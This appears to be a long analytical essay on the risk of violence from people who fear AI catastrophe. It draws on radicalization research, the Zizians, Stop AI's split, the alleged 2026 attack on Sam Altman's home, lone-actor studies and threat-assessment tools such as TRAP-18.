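The AI protests' peaceful record is also harder to interpret because the protests are so much smaller. The largest CND demonstrations drew at least 250,000 people, compared with the 300 or so who marched in London in February 2026. Even if one in every thousand AI protesters were going to attack someone, there would be about a three-in-four chance that none of those 300 would. The nuclear protests were large enough, and lasted long enough, to show that violence was rare among the people who joined them, but the AI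 protests have been too small and too brief to show this.

The most worrying difference between the nuclear and AI cases is the choice of targets. It is easier for a frightened person to believe, wrongly, that killing one famous AI executive would stop the danger than it was for a CND member to believe that killing a general would end the arms race. Data centres are more like nuclear power stations, in that opponents can see them, object to them for local reasons and sometimes stop them one at a time. If AI followed the nuclear pattern, we would expect more violence over data centres than over the risk of extinction. The shooting in Indianapolis fits that expectation, but the attack on Sam Altman's home doesn't.

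People who fear AI catastrophe have no armed ally like ETA. But violent groups with wider aims could take up the issue, as they did with nuclear power. In 2012, Italian anarchists shot the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare in the leg. Some anarchists already call for attacks on AI.

Nuclear protesters could also lose and try again. Cruise missiles reached Greenham Common in 1983, but a treaty the superpowers signed in 1987 had removed them by 1991. Someone who believes that people could never switch off a superintelligent AI expects no second chance, and may find it harder to be patient after a defeat.

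## Why do breakaway groups turn more violent than the movements they leave?

Members who grow impatient after a defeat sometimes leave a movement and start their own group. By 1969, years of marches had failed to end the Vietnam War, and a few hundred American students broke with the antiwar movement. Some of them later took up bombing. Most splits don't lead to bombings, and some groups leave because they want to be more moderate. Researchers usually study the breakaway groups that became violent, so nobody has a reliable figure for how many do. Researchers understand better how a small group can come to accept acts that the larger movement would have rejected.

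### How small groups change

*Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) lists twelve ways people become more extreme. Five apply to small groups: discussion among like-minded people, isolation under threat, competition with rival groups, conflict with the state, and competition among a group's own members.

People who lean the same way on an issue usually lean further that way after discussing it, which psychologists call group polarization. In a typical experiment, strangers fill in a questionnaire before and after discussing an issue. Their second answers are closer together, and the average has moved further in the direction most of them already favoured. Only the researcher sees the answers, so people aren't just going along with the group to avoid conflict.

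Psychologists have two explanations, and experiments support both. One is that people hear new arguments in the discussion, most of which favour the side they were already on. The other is that people admire members who are a little more committed than average and don't want to look less committed than the rest, so the average keeps rising.

If most members oppose violence, polarization through discussion should make them oppose it more, so the danger is greater after moderates have left. Suppose ten members rate how far they would go in breaking the law, and each gives a different score from 1 to 10. The average is 5.5, and five of the ten score above 5. If the three most cautious members quit, the average rises to 7 and five of the remaining seven score above 5, although nobody has changed their mind. The next discussion is then likely to push the group further towards breaking the law.

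Isolation makes these pressures stronger. Members of an underground cell, much like soldiers in combat, depend on one another for their lives and see few other people. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that this gives a group unusual power over its members' morals. People can't settle by measurement whether a killing is justified, so they rely on the agreement of people they trust. Someone who sees only the other members of a cell will hear one opinion, without colleagues, relatives or a church to offer others.

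A single person also seldom holds out against a unanimous group, though two or more sometimes can. A very close group may then expel the dissenters or even kill them. In 1972, Japanese police found the bodies of 14 members of the far-left United Red Army whom their own comrades had killed.

In the polarization experiments, strangers briefly discuss topics such as foreign aid, so the results can't show that discussion leads anyone to kill. The evidence about violent groups comes mostly from interviews and memoirs, in which former members have reasons to blame the group for their own actions.

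### The Weather Underground

The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied how the Red Brigades in Italy and the Red Army Faction in West Germany grew out of the student protests of the 1960s. McCauley and Moskalenko draw on her research to describe a process they call condensation. Police crack down on a protest, and most of the protesters decide that the risk is too high and go home. Those who stay tend to be the most committed, and they have friends who are in prison or dead. After several crackdowns, a tiny part of the original movement may go underground.

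Friendship mattered at each stage. Della Porta found that some small political groups voted on whether to join the underground and then joined together. Volker Speitel, a West German militant, took up arms after Holger Meins, a member of the Red Army Faction, died on hunger strike in prison. "Reflection was not possible anymore," he recalled. In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), della Porta added Basque and Islamist groups to the comparison and found that once a group is underground, its members spend their energy on hiding and weapons, and their ideology becomes harder for outsiders to understand.

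The Weather Underground followed a similar path. Students for a Democratic Society, the largest radical student organization in the United States, had perhaps 100,000 members when it split in June 1969. One faction, the Weathermen, took over the national office. That October the Weathermen called for street fighting in Chicago and expected thousands of people, but only a few hundred came. Fred Hampton, a local Black Panther leader, publicly condemned the action.

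The Weathermen became more extreme after this failure. They lived in collectives, where members criticized one another for hours, and they tried to abolish monogamy because couples might be more loyal to each other than to the group. McCauley and Moskalenko cite an account by Peter Collier and David Horowitz in which members competed to be the most radical. Collier and Horowitz had turned against the left, but former members have described similar sessions. In December 1969, Chicago police shot Hampton dead in his apartment. The killing convinced many Weathermen that peaceful protest was finished.

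In March 1970, a bomb that the Weather Underground had meant for a dance at an army base exploded in a New York townhouse, killing three of the group's members. The surviving leaders then decided to avoid killing people. For several years they bombed government and company buildings, usually after a warning.

Isolation and closeness didn't determine how violent the Weathermen would be. Members were even more cut off after the explosion, yet they chose less deadly attacks. The 1969 split also produced other factions that shared much of the Weathermen's ideology but condemned their tactics and never went underground. A close group puts strong pressure on members to agree, but what they agree on can change, especially after a shock.

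### Competing for supporters

Outbidding occurs when rival groups compete for supporters by using more extreme acts. The political scientist Mia Bloom developed the idea in *Dying to Kill* (2005), mainly to explain Palestinian suicide bombings after 2000. Several groups were competing for the same population's loyalty, and polls showed growing approval of such attacks. McCauley and Moskalenko note that even the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, a Marxist group whose doctrine included no heavenly reward, began suicide attacks when it seemed to be losing relevance.

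Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explained in 2006 why violence might win a breakaway group support. Supporters can't easily tell which leaders would fight hard for them and which would sell them out in negotiations. An attack that requires sacrifice from a group is evidence that the group is serious.

The same logic implies that groups will hold back when their supporters dislike violence. McCauley and Moskalenko describe the IRA apologizing and narrowing its targets after attacks that went further than its sympathizers would accept. Support for Palestinian suicide attacks fell after the Oslo peace accords, and the number of attacks also fell sharply.

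Researchers who tested the theory on larger samples got mixed results. Michael Findley and Joseph Young studied attacks worldwide in 2012 and found little evidence that having more armed groups led to more terrorism, including suicide terrorism. Stephen Nemeth reported in 2014 that competition was associated with more attacks by nationalist and religious groups but fewer by left-wing ones. In 2015, Justin Conrad and Kevin Greene found that competing groups carried out more severe attacks. These results may be compatible, since a group can try to stand out with one shocking attack instead of many small ones. But the number of groups is a crude measure of rivalry, and violence can create new groups, so it is hard to tell whether rivalry causes violence or violence causes rivalry.

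The theory probably doesn't fit a small protest movement well. Armed nationalist groups claim to represent a population that can supply them with recruits, money and hiding places, and some of that population approves of attacks on the enemy. People who campaign against dangerous AI depend on volunteers, donors and politicians, most of whom would withdraw their support if a group turned violent. If Pause AI and Stop AI were competing after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, they were competing to look peaceful. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

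A member of a small group may care more about the approval of a dozen friends than about public opinion. The Weathermen kept escalating after most of the left had rejected them. For AI campaigners, competition for status within an isolated group is therefore a more plausible danger than competition between organizations.

### The Zizians

The Zizians came from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, whose members try to reason more clearly and often worry about AI. Authorities describe the blogger Jack "Ziz" LaSota as the group's leader. LaSota accused rationalist organizations of betraying their principles, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. Those organizations then kept their distance from the group. Some of the group later lived in trucks on a landlord's property in Vallejo, California.

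ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes the six deaths linked to the group. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

| Deaths | What happened, or what authorities allege | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A group member (2022) and the landlord (2025), California | The member died during an attack on the landlord, who was later killed | Prosecutors charged a man with the landlord's murder in January 2025 |
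| A married couple, Pennsylvania, 2022 | Their daughter, a group member, took part in shooting them and did not act alone | Prosecutors charged her with murder in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| A Border Patrol agent and a group member, Vermont, 2025 | Both died in a shootout on a highway | Another member had pleaded not guilty to murder as of June 2026 |

LaSota faces trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland, including a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that LaSota would act as her own lawyer in the federal case.

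Commentators disagree about how far fear of AI contributed to the deaths. In *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, Cathell (2026) describes stopping AI as the group's one shared mission. ABC News reports a wider mixture of radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

The victims don't fit Cathell's account well. None of the four people killed outside the group worked on AI. The landlord had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the earlier attack. The Pennsylvania couple were estranged from their daughter, and the mother had texted her an apology hours before they died. The Vermont shootout began when agents stopped a car. If the allegations are true, personal conflict and fear of the police explain these deaths better than a plan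 to stop AI.

Fear of AI may still have contributed indirectly. It helped bring the members together, and people who think the fate of the world depends on their choices may treat an ordinary quarrel as a matter of principle. LaSota also argued on her blog that people should never give in to threats, drawing on ideas about decision-making popular among rationalists. Someone who took this literally would find it hard to back down from a landlord or a police officer. But many rationalists know the same ideas and worry about AI, and nearly all of them are peaceful.

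Isolation fits the case better than outbidding, since the group had no rival to outdo and wasn't trying to win public support. Its members had lost many of the friends who might have argued with them. Their isolation was also partly a result of their own actions, because people hiding from the police have to avoid outsiders.

### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Stop AI began with a disagreement over tactics. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through Pause AI and bonded over civil resistance, which Pause AI doesn't allow. "I kicked them out," the head of Pause AI US told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members began blocking OpenAI's doors.

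The new group was more disruptive than the old one, but it kept a rule against violence. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* (2025) reports that three defendants readily admitted to blocking business at OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that one member, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail sentence in August 2026 over a blockade. That sentence was for civil disobedience and was unrelated to the allegations against Kirchner.

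Stop AI's leaders were already arguing over money and control of its social media accounts, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. In November 2025, the group accused Kirchner, a founder, of assault and of renouncing nonviolence. On 21 November he missed a court hearing on trespassing and other charges, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day, after callers told police he had threatened to go there and "murder people".

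Nobody is known to have been hurt at OpenAI, and the assault and the threat remain allegations. Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an arrest or charges over either allegation.

Kirchner's break with Stop AI can't show that breakaway groups become violent, because he was one man and there is no evidence that he took a faction with him. The members who stayed in Stop AI kept to nonviolence. The sequence superficially resembles condensation, in which each break leaves a smaller and more militant remnant. Pause AI kept within the law, Stop AI broke it peacefully, and Kirchner reportedly wanted to go further. But a quarrel over money may have mattered as much as any disagreement about tactics.

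### Should a movement expel risky members?

A movement that keeps someone who advocates violence gives that person an audience, and possibly money and recruits. If others start to agree, discussion may make the whole group more extreme. Expelling the person limits this danger and makes the movement's rule against violence believable. City Journal, although hostile to the anti-AI movement, credited Stop AI with publicizing Kirchner's disappearance and alerting the police.

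But an expelled member also loses the people most likely to notice a change or argue back. Being rejected may make things worse. In 2018 Clara Pretus and colleagues studied 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona who had expressed some support for violent jihad. They excluded some of the men from a ball-tossing computer game, and the excluded men became more willing to fight and die for values they had not held sacred. The study was small, and the researchers measured willingness by the men's own ratings, not their actions. Being left out of a ball game is also a milder rejection than losing a circle of friends.

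No study appears to have followed people expelled from protest groups and compared them with similar people the groups kept. The best course may be for a group to end the person's membership and their access to money, plans and followers, while a trusted friend stays in touch if that is safe. If the person has made a threat, the group should also tell the police and the people at risk, as Stop AI did.

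Stop AI had a chance to do something similar with the man later accused of attacking Altman's home. He joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone gave him a firm yes, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack. The answer was right, but a moderator could also have written to him privately to ask why he wanted to know. Nobody can know whether more contact would have changed anything.

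## How do lone attackers come to act, and what part do personal crises play?

Most people who want a cause to succeed would rather someone else took the risks, which economists call the free-rider problem. Armies overcome it partly through friendship. American soldiers in the Second World War told researchers that not letting their comrades down mattered far more to them in combat than pay, medals or democracy. Members of an underground cell also have comrades, who urge them on and would despise them for backing out. Lone actors, who plan and carry out attacks without direction from a group, have no such comrades, so their attacks are harder to explain. Researchers have looked for explanations in attackers' private troubles and in how strongly they feel other people's suffering.

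### Who acts alone

In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert concluded that lone actors had no single profile. They had studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism in the United States or Europe since 1990, and who had either been convicted or died during the attack. A few had worked in pairs or had loose ties to a group. Nearly all were men, but their ages ranged from 15 to 69. About 40% were unemployed, just over half seemed socially isolated, and about a third had a history of mental illness or personality disorder.

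In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2013) studied lone terrorists indirectly. They drew on their earlier comparison, made with a colleague, of two kinds of American attackers who mostly act alone out of grievance: 41 people who attacked schools, and 83 "assassins" who attacked a prominent person or came close to doing so. Schoolchildren and adults who stalk politicians have little else in common, so any trait they share might also be common among lone terrorists.

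| Characteristic | School attackers | Assassins |
|---|---|---|
| Had a grievance | 81% | 67% |
| History of depression, despair or suicidal thoughts | 78% | 44% |
| Had suffered a loss or personal crisis | 98% | almost half |
| Had used weapons outside the military | 63% | 71% |

These figures have no comparison group of people who didn't attack anyone. The 98% is less striking than it looks because it includes any major loss, real or perceived. Many peaceful teenagers could report such a loss, and many Americans have fired a gun.

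Jeff Gruenewald, Steven Chermak and Joshua Freilich compared people on the American far right who killed alone with those who killed as part of a group. The lone killers were younger and more likely to have a military background, to have a mental illness, or to have lost a partner through separation, divorce or death. These findings suggest how lone killers differ from those who kill in groups, but not how they differ from peaceful people with the same views.

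### What a diagnosis can explain

Emily Corner and Paul Gill published the best-known comparison of mental illness in 2015. They matched the 119 lone actors with 119 members of terrorist groups and found a history of mental illness in 38 of the lone actors but only four of the group members. The odds of such a history were about 13.5 times as high for the lone actors.

Part of this gap may be due to how groups recruit. A group that depends on secrecy has good reason to turn away anyone who seems unreliable, and someone it rejects can still attack alone. But the figure for group members, about 3%, is suspiciously low. Roughly one in five American adults has a mental illness in any year, so either the groups screened their recruits very thoroughly or many illnesses went unrecorded. Reporters usually look harder into a lone attacker's medical history than into that of one member of a large cell,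 and defence lawyers have a reason to raise it in court.

The lone actors' figure isn't obviously high either. In large surveys, nearly half of Americans meet the criteria for some mental disorder at some point in their lives. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because surveys include many disorders that were never diagnosed by a doctor or reported in a newspaper. The difference is clearer for schizophrenia, which Corner, Gill and Oliver Mason found in 8.5% of lone actors in a later study of 153, compared with about 1% of the general population.

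An illness may be more common among attackers without having caused their attacks. Losing a job or a marriage can make someone both depressed and angry at the world, and months of secretly planning a crime could damage anyone's health. An attacker may also have had an illness that had nothing to do with the decision to attack. To call the illness a cause, a researcher would need reason to think the person would not have attacked without it.

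Most people diagnosed with a mental illness are never violent. Seena Fazel and colleagues followed about 8,000 Swedes with schizophrenia, one of the illnesses most often associated with violence, and found in 2009 that 13% had a conviction for a violent crime, compared with 5% of the general population. Much of the extra risk was among people who also misused drugs or alcohol. Among those who didn't, 8.5% had a conviction. Terrorism is far rarer than violent crime in general. The 38 lone actors with a history of mental illness in Gill and colleagues' study came from two continents and more than two decades, while tens of millions of Americans have a mental illness every year.

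### Two tentative profiles

McCauley and Moskalenko suggest there may be at least two kinds of lone attacker. The "disconnected-disordered" have a grievance, some experience with weapons, few social ties and often a psychological disorder. The "caring-compelled" have friends, families and no obvious illness, but feel other people's suffering unusually strongly and think it is their personal duty to end or avenge it. They base this second category on three people and suspect it is the rarer of the two.

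In 1877 the governor of St Petersburg, Fyodor Trepov, ordered guards to flog a student prisoner who had not taken off his hat. Vera Zasulich, a young radical who had never met the student, was outraged that nobody punished Trepov. She shot and wounded him, then waited for the police. At her trial she said she had acted on her conscience, and the jury acquitted her.

Clayton Waagner, an American with convictions for theft, opposed abortion but did nothing about it until he held his stillborn granddaughter in January 1999. He said he heard God ask how he could grieve for one child when he allowed millions to die. He began stalking abortion doctors but could not bring himself to shoot one. In 2001 he sent more than 550 hoax anthrax letters to clinics instead.

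Humam al-Balawi, the Jordanian doctor who killed CIA officers in Afghanistan, had wanted to treat children, and his wife said their deaths in air strikes distressed him. In a video recorded before his attack, he said he feared people would think him a liar if he died in bed after urging others to become martyrs. McCauley and Moskalenko call this profile "caring-consistency", because such people feel they must live up to their own words.

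None of the three is a clear example of a caring person attacking alone. Zasulich planned her attack with a friend, who was to kill a different official. Al-Balawi got his bomb from militants. Waagner never shot anyone, and his family had just suffered the kind of loss that the psychologists associate with disconnected attackers. Most of the evidence of compassion also comes from the attackers or people close to them, who had an obvious reason to describe the motive as love. But the extremism scholar Jeffrey Kaplan found something similar in a 1995 study of violent anti-abortion activists, most of whom had first been moved to act by an emotional experience of identifying with aborted babies.

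People who fear AI catastrophe often describe their motive as concern for others. Someone looking only for angry loners among them would miss a sociable, conscientious person who had decided that doing nothing was unforgivable. But compassion is useless as a warning sign, because it also leads people to become nurses and give money to strangers. Zasulich, Waagner and al-Balawi reacted to victims they had seen or read about. Psychologists have often found that people feel more for one identifiable person than for a large number, so most people may react less strongly to the prospect of billions of future deaths than Waagner did to one stillborn child.

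### When a loss meets a cause

Social psychologists call it "unfreezing" when a crisis cuts someone off from the people and routines that kept their life steady. McCauley and Moskalenko list the loss of a loved one, a job, a home or a way of life as possible triggers. Someone in this position has less to lose by going to prison and may have fewer friends to object to a bad idea. They may also be looking for a new purpose, and a cause can provide one by making them feel that the world needs them.

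Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, fits this description better than most. He had turned to religion after his parents died, seemed to have no close relationships at his new base, and was about to deploy to Afghanistan for a war he regarded as a war on Islam. He also felt discriminated against as a Muslim, so his personal and political grievances had the same source.

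Something similar could happen with AI. A designer who loses work to software also loses income and a sense of being useful, and can blame the companies that some people accuse of endangering everyone. Belief in AI doom can also cause personal losses. A student who expects the world to end within a few years may become isolated after dropping out of university or quarreling with parents who find the fear absurd.

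Personal crises are too common to explain violence by themselves, and most people who go through one do not become violent. Accounts of a single turning point can also mislead, because researchers who already know about an attack will look for a loss that came before it.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Most of what the public knows about Daniel Moreno-Gama, the Texan accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, comes from prosecutors trying to convict him, lawyers defending him, and campaign groups that want to show he was never one of them.

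He was 20 at the time of the attack. His lawyers say he had attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. About two years before the attack, he joined the public chat server of Pause AI, where he posted 34 messages. According to Goldman, the group said none of them explicitly called for violence. One post linked to him, dated 3 December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also wrote essays about the danger of AI. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that they described AI systems as already capable of deception, and that his tone hardened over time.

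Journalists working on a podcast about AI found him on Stop AI's forum, where he used the name "Butlerian Jihad", from the *Dune* novels. One of them spoke to him in January 2026 and recalled in Longview Investigations that he was worried about "the impending extinction of humanity".

The main account of the attack is an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It alleges that early on 10 April Moreno-Gama threw an incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than 90 minutes later, he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

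Officers say they found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. In the part titled "Your Last Warning", according to Villalobos, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Another part discussed "our impending extinction". The last part was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

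State prosecutors brought eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May. He also faces federal charges of trying to destroy property and of possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) says prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports left out that condition.

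### His health, and the state of the case

The defendant's lawyers have blamed a mental health crisis from the start. At his first hearing, on 14 April, his public defender said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and called the case "a property crime at best". Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) also quotes his parents, who said they had been trying to get him effective treatment. The district attorney replied that the defendant's writings showed he intended to commit murder. Autism is a developmental condition rather than a mental illness, and most autistic people are never violent.

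The suspect's lawyer later said that his client had sought help for problems including psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over, and argued that the suspect had planned the attack for weeks. In May, a judge refused to release him before trial, without ruling on his guilt. According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public.

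A person can prepare carefully to act on a delusion, so planning doesn't rule out psychosis. An attacker with psychosis can also have a political motive. Corner and Gill question the assumption that an attacker must be either ill or ideologically motivated.

In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that the defendant's lawyers wanted mental health diversion, which in California lets a judge pause a case for treatment and drop the charges if the treatment succeeds. By 8 July they had decided not to pursue it for the time being, although the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set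 19 August for a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. Whether that hearing took place is unclear from public reports, and no verdict has been reported in either case.

AI safety groups condemned the attack within days. Pause AI said it existed because everyone deserved to be safe, including Altman and his family (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The head of the Future of Life Institute, Pause AI's largest funder, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate (WTOP, *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home*, 2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but told an interviewer it was time to consider how to stop people developing extremist ideas inspired by its debates (The Philadelphia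 Inquirer, 2026).

### How well the research fits him

If the defence is right about his health, Moreno-Gama fits the "disordered" part of one profile, but it is less clear that he was "disconnected". His lawyers say he had a job, a supportive family and a church, though they were trying to persuade a judge to release him. The prosecutor answered that this support had not stopped him. No bereavement, breakup or lost job has come to light. The affidavit refers to his "former" college, which might mean he had dropped out, but his lawyer said he was attending college before the attack.

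His alleged remark about sincerity fits the caring-compelled profile better, and closely resembles al-Balawi's fear of looking like a liar. Both men apparently felt they had to act because they had urged others to. But the published extracts from his document contain more threats than compassion, so they don't show that he felt other people's suffering unusually strongly.

He may not have acted alone. Maxwell reports that police were considering whether he had coordinated with someone, and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the published reports do not say that police found an accomplice.

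He had worried about AI for about two years before the attack, but his lawyers say his psychiatric treatment began only that February. He may have been able to live with the fear until he became ill. The fear may also have helped make him ill, or an illness nobody had noticed may have been behind his earliest posts. People with psychosis often build delusions from whatever is in the news, so he might have fixed on a different danger in another decade. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and a trial may not either, because a jury has to decide what he did and intended, not what he would have done if he had been well or had never read about AI.

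About a third of Americans aged 18 to 25 have some mental illness in a given year, so an attacker his age could easily have one by coincidence. Psychosis is much rarer, so it would be stronger evidence that his mental health played a part. But to learn how mental illness and fear of AI interact, researchers would also need data on people who had both and never hurt anyone, and those people do not appear in court records.

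## Can a dangerous believer be recognized in advance?

Nearly everyone who goes through a personal crisis while fearing AI catastrophe will stay peaceful, so a profile based on those two facts would describe thousands of harmless people. Psychologists and police officers who try to prevent attacks mostly use threat assessment instead. They start with a particular person who has worried somebody, judge from behaviour whether that person is moving towards violence, and decide how to intervene.

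### Why assessors watch behaviour

On 14 July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, note that he had been planning the attack for up to a year. But he had returned to practising Islam only three months before the attack and showed signs of religious radicalization only in the last two weeks. Police looking for radical believers would therefore have had only about two weeks to identify him.

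Opinions also do little to distinguish violent extremists from nonviolent ones. Bastiaens and colleagues cite interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists, 30 of whom had used violence. Of those 30, 87% had supported violence, compared with 76% of the others. Behaviour differed more. In several studies, people who became violent were more likely to have sought training beforehand.

Belief and behaviour can be hard to separate, because telling people what you believe is itself a behaviour. John Horgan and colleagues studied 183 people convicted in the United States of terrorism connected with al-Qaeda. About 94% of those whose only role was violent had openly expressed extremist ideology, compared with roughly a fifth of those who had only helped or supported others. But the violent group contained only 16 people.

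Threat assessment also differs from the risk assessments that psychologists write for parole boards, which estimate how likely someone is to be violent compared with similar people. As Allely and Wicks (2022) explain in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, a threat assessment is more urgent and always comes with a plan for managing the person.

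### Eight warning behaviours

In 2012, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues published a list of eight warning behaviours based on research into planned violence such as assassinations and school shootings. They meant the list to help assessors notice when someone's risk is rising quickly.

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada online about these behaviours. All of them admitted having threatened someone with violence, and 133 had later committed or attempted a violent act.

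| Warning behaviour | What it means | Violent people who showed it | Nonviolent people who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests one's ability | 62% | 15% |
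| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent to harm | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | 83% | 73% |

On average, the violent participants had shown 5.3 of the eight behaviours and the nonviolent ones 2.1. When the researchers considered all eight together, pathway, energy burst and novel aggression were the best predictors, and each multiplied the odds of violence by about three or four.

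The survey participants were paid volunteers describing their own past, and "violence" included shoving and spitting, so the percentages may not apply to terrorists. Direct threats were common in both groups because everyone in the survey had threatened somebody. Terrorists who act alone have good reason not to warn their target, and Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, cites research in which only about one in five gave a warning. The magazine still advises investigating every direct threat, because a few of the people who make them intend to attack.

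### The TRAP-18

Meloy later built these behaviours into the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which professionals in North America, Europe and Australia use to assess possible lone attackers. It adds ten "distal" characteristics, which usually develop over a longer time:

- a personal grievance combined with moral outrage
- an ideology that justifies the attack
- failure to join an extremist group
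- dependence on an online community
- a thwarted career
- thinking that becomes simpler and more absolute
- failure to form a lasting sexual relationship
- a mental disorder
- unusual creativity in planning
- a history of criminal violence

A trained assessor marks each of the 18 items as present, absent or unknown. Allely and Wicks stress that there is no cut-off score. Even one warning behaviour calls for active management, such as interviewing the person and talking to their family. Someone with only distal characteristics needs regular review.

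The distal items would be especially misleading among people who fear AI catastrophe. A harmless student might feel moral outrage at AI companies, have most of their friends online and think AI has ruined their career. A study of 80 people by Nils Böckler and colleagues provides some evidence that assessors should give these items less weight. The full TRAP-18 identified 65% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When the researchers dropped the distal items and weighted the rest, it identified 80% and wrongly flagged 7%.

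German researchers developed a similar tool, LATERAN-IT, for Islamist plots. They compared 48 people who had planned or carried out attacks with 52 suspects who turned out to be innocent. The tool identified 85% of the first group and wrongly flagged 10% of the second. According to Bastiaens and colleagues, a later study with new cases confirmed these results.

All these figures come from cases whose outcome was already known. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools and found none in which researchers assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Hindsight may therefore have made the tools look more accurate than they are.

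Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues pooled four studies of the TRAP-18, covering 238 people, and found a strong average correlation of 0.62 between its scores and violence, but the correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. Assessors usually agreed well with one another in research settings, but one of the two studies of everyday practice found much weaker agreement on some items. Meloy co-wrote most of the validation studies and may earn royalties from the tool. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that such tools are useful checklists but should not be the only basis for an important security decision.

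Age may matter too. According to *TRAP 18 and Young People Final Report* (2026), an Australian study of people aged 14 to 25, the tool is useful for that group, but assessors have to allow for differences in how young people behave. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home was 20.

### How often do attackers tell someone?

Leakage is the warning behaviour that friends are best placed to notice, but estimates of how common it is vary widely:

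| Attackers studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 52 lone terrorists in the United States, 1972–2015 | Someone else knew of the planning or preparation | about 25% |
| 170 mass public shooters in the United States, 1966–2019 | The attacker had communicated an intent to do harm | 46% |
| 119 lone actors in the United States and Europe | The attacker had told family or friends of the intent | 64% |
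| 48 Islamist attackers and plotters in Germany | Any words or actions that revealed violent ideas or plans | 96% |

The first row comes from an FBI study that HSToday describes, the second from *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, the third from Gill, Horgan and Deckert's study, and the fourth from the research behind LATERAN-IT. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted, since far more attackers hint at violence than describe a plan. Only 35 of the 79 mass shooters who revealed their intentions mentioned a mass shooting, while the rest spoke of violence in general. About two-thirds of the 79 revealed their intentions in person and only ten did so online, so monitoring the internet would have missed most of them.

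Warning signs often appear early enough to allow a response. The German attackers showed them an average of 12 months beforehand, and *Lone actor terrorist attack planning and preparation*, a study of 55 cases, found that lone attackers generally leak their motives and capabilities months or even years ahead. But a remark made a year before an attack can sound just like an angry remark that never leads to violence. Other signs are less common. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) found a noticeable change in behaviour in 34% of lone-actor terrorists.

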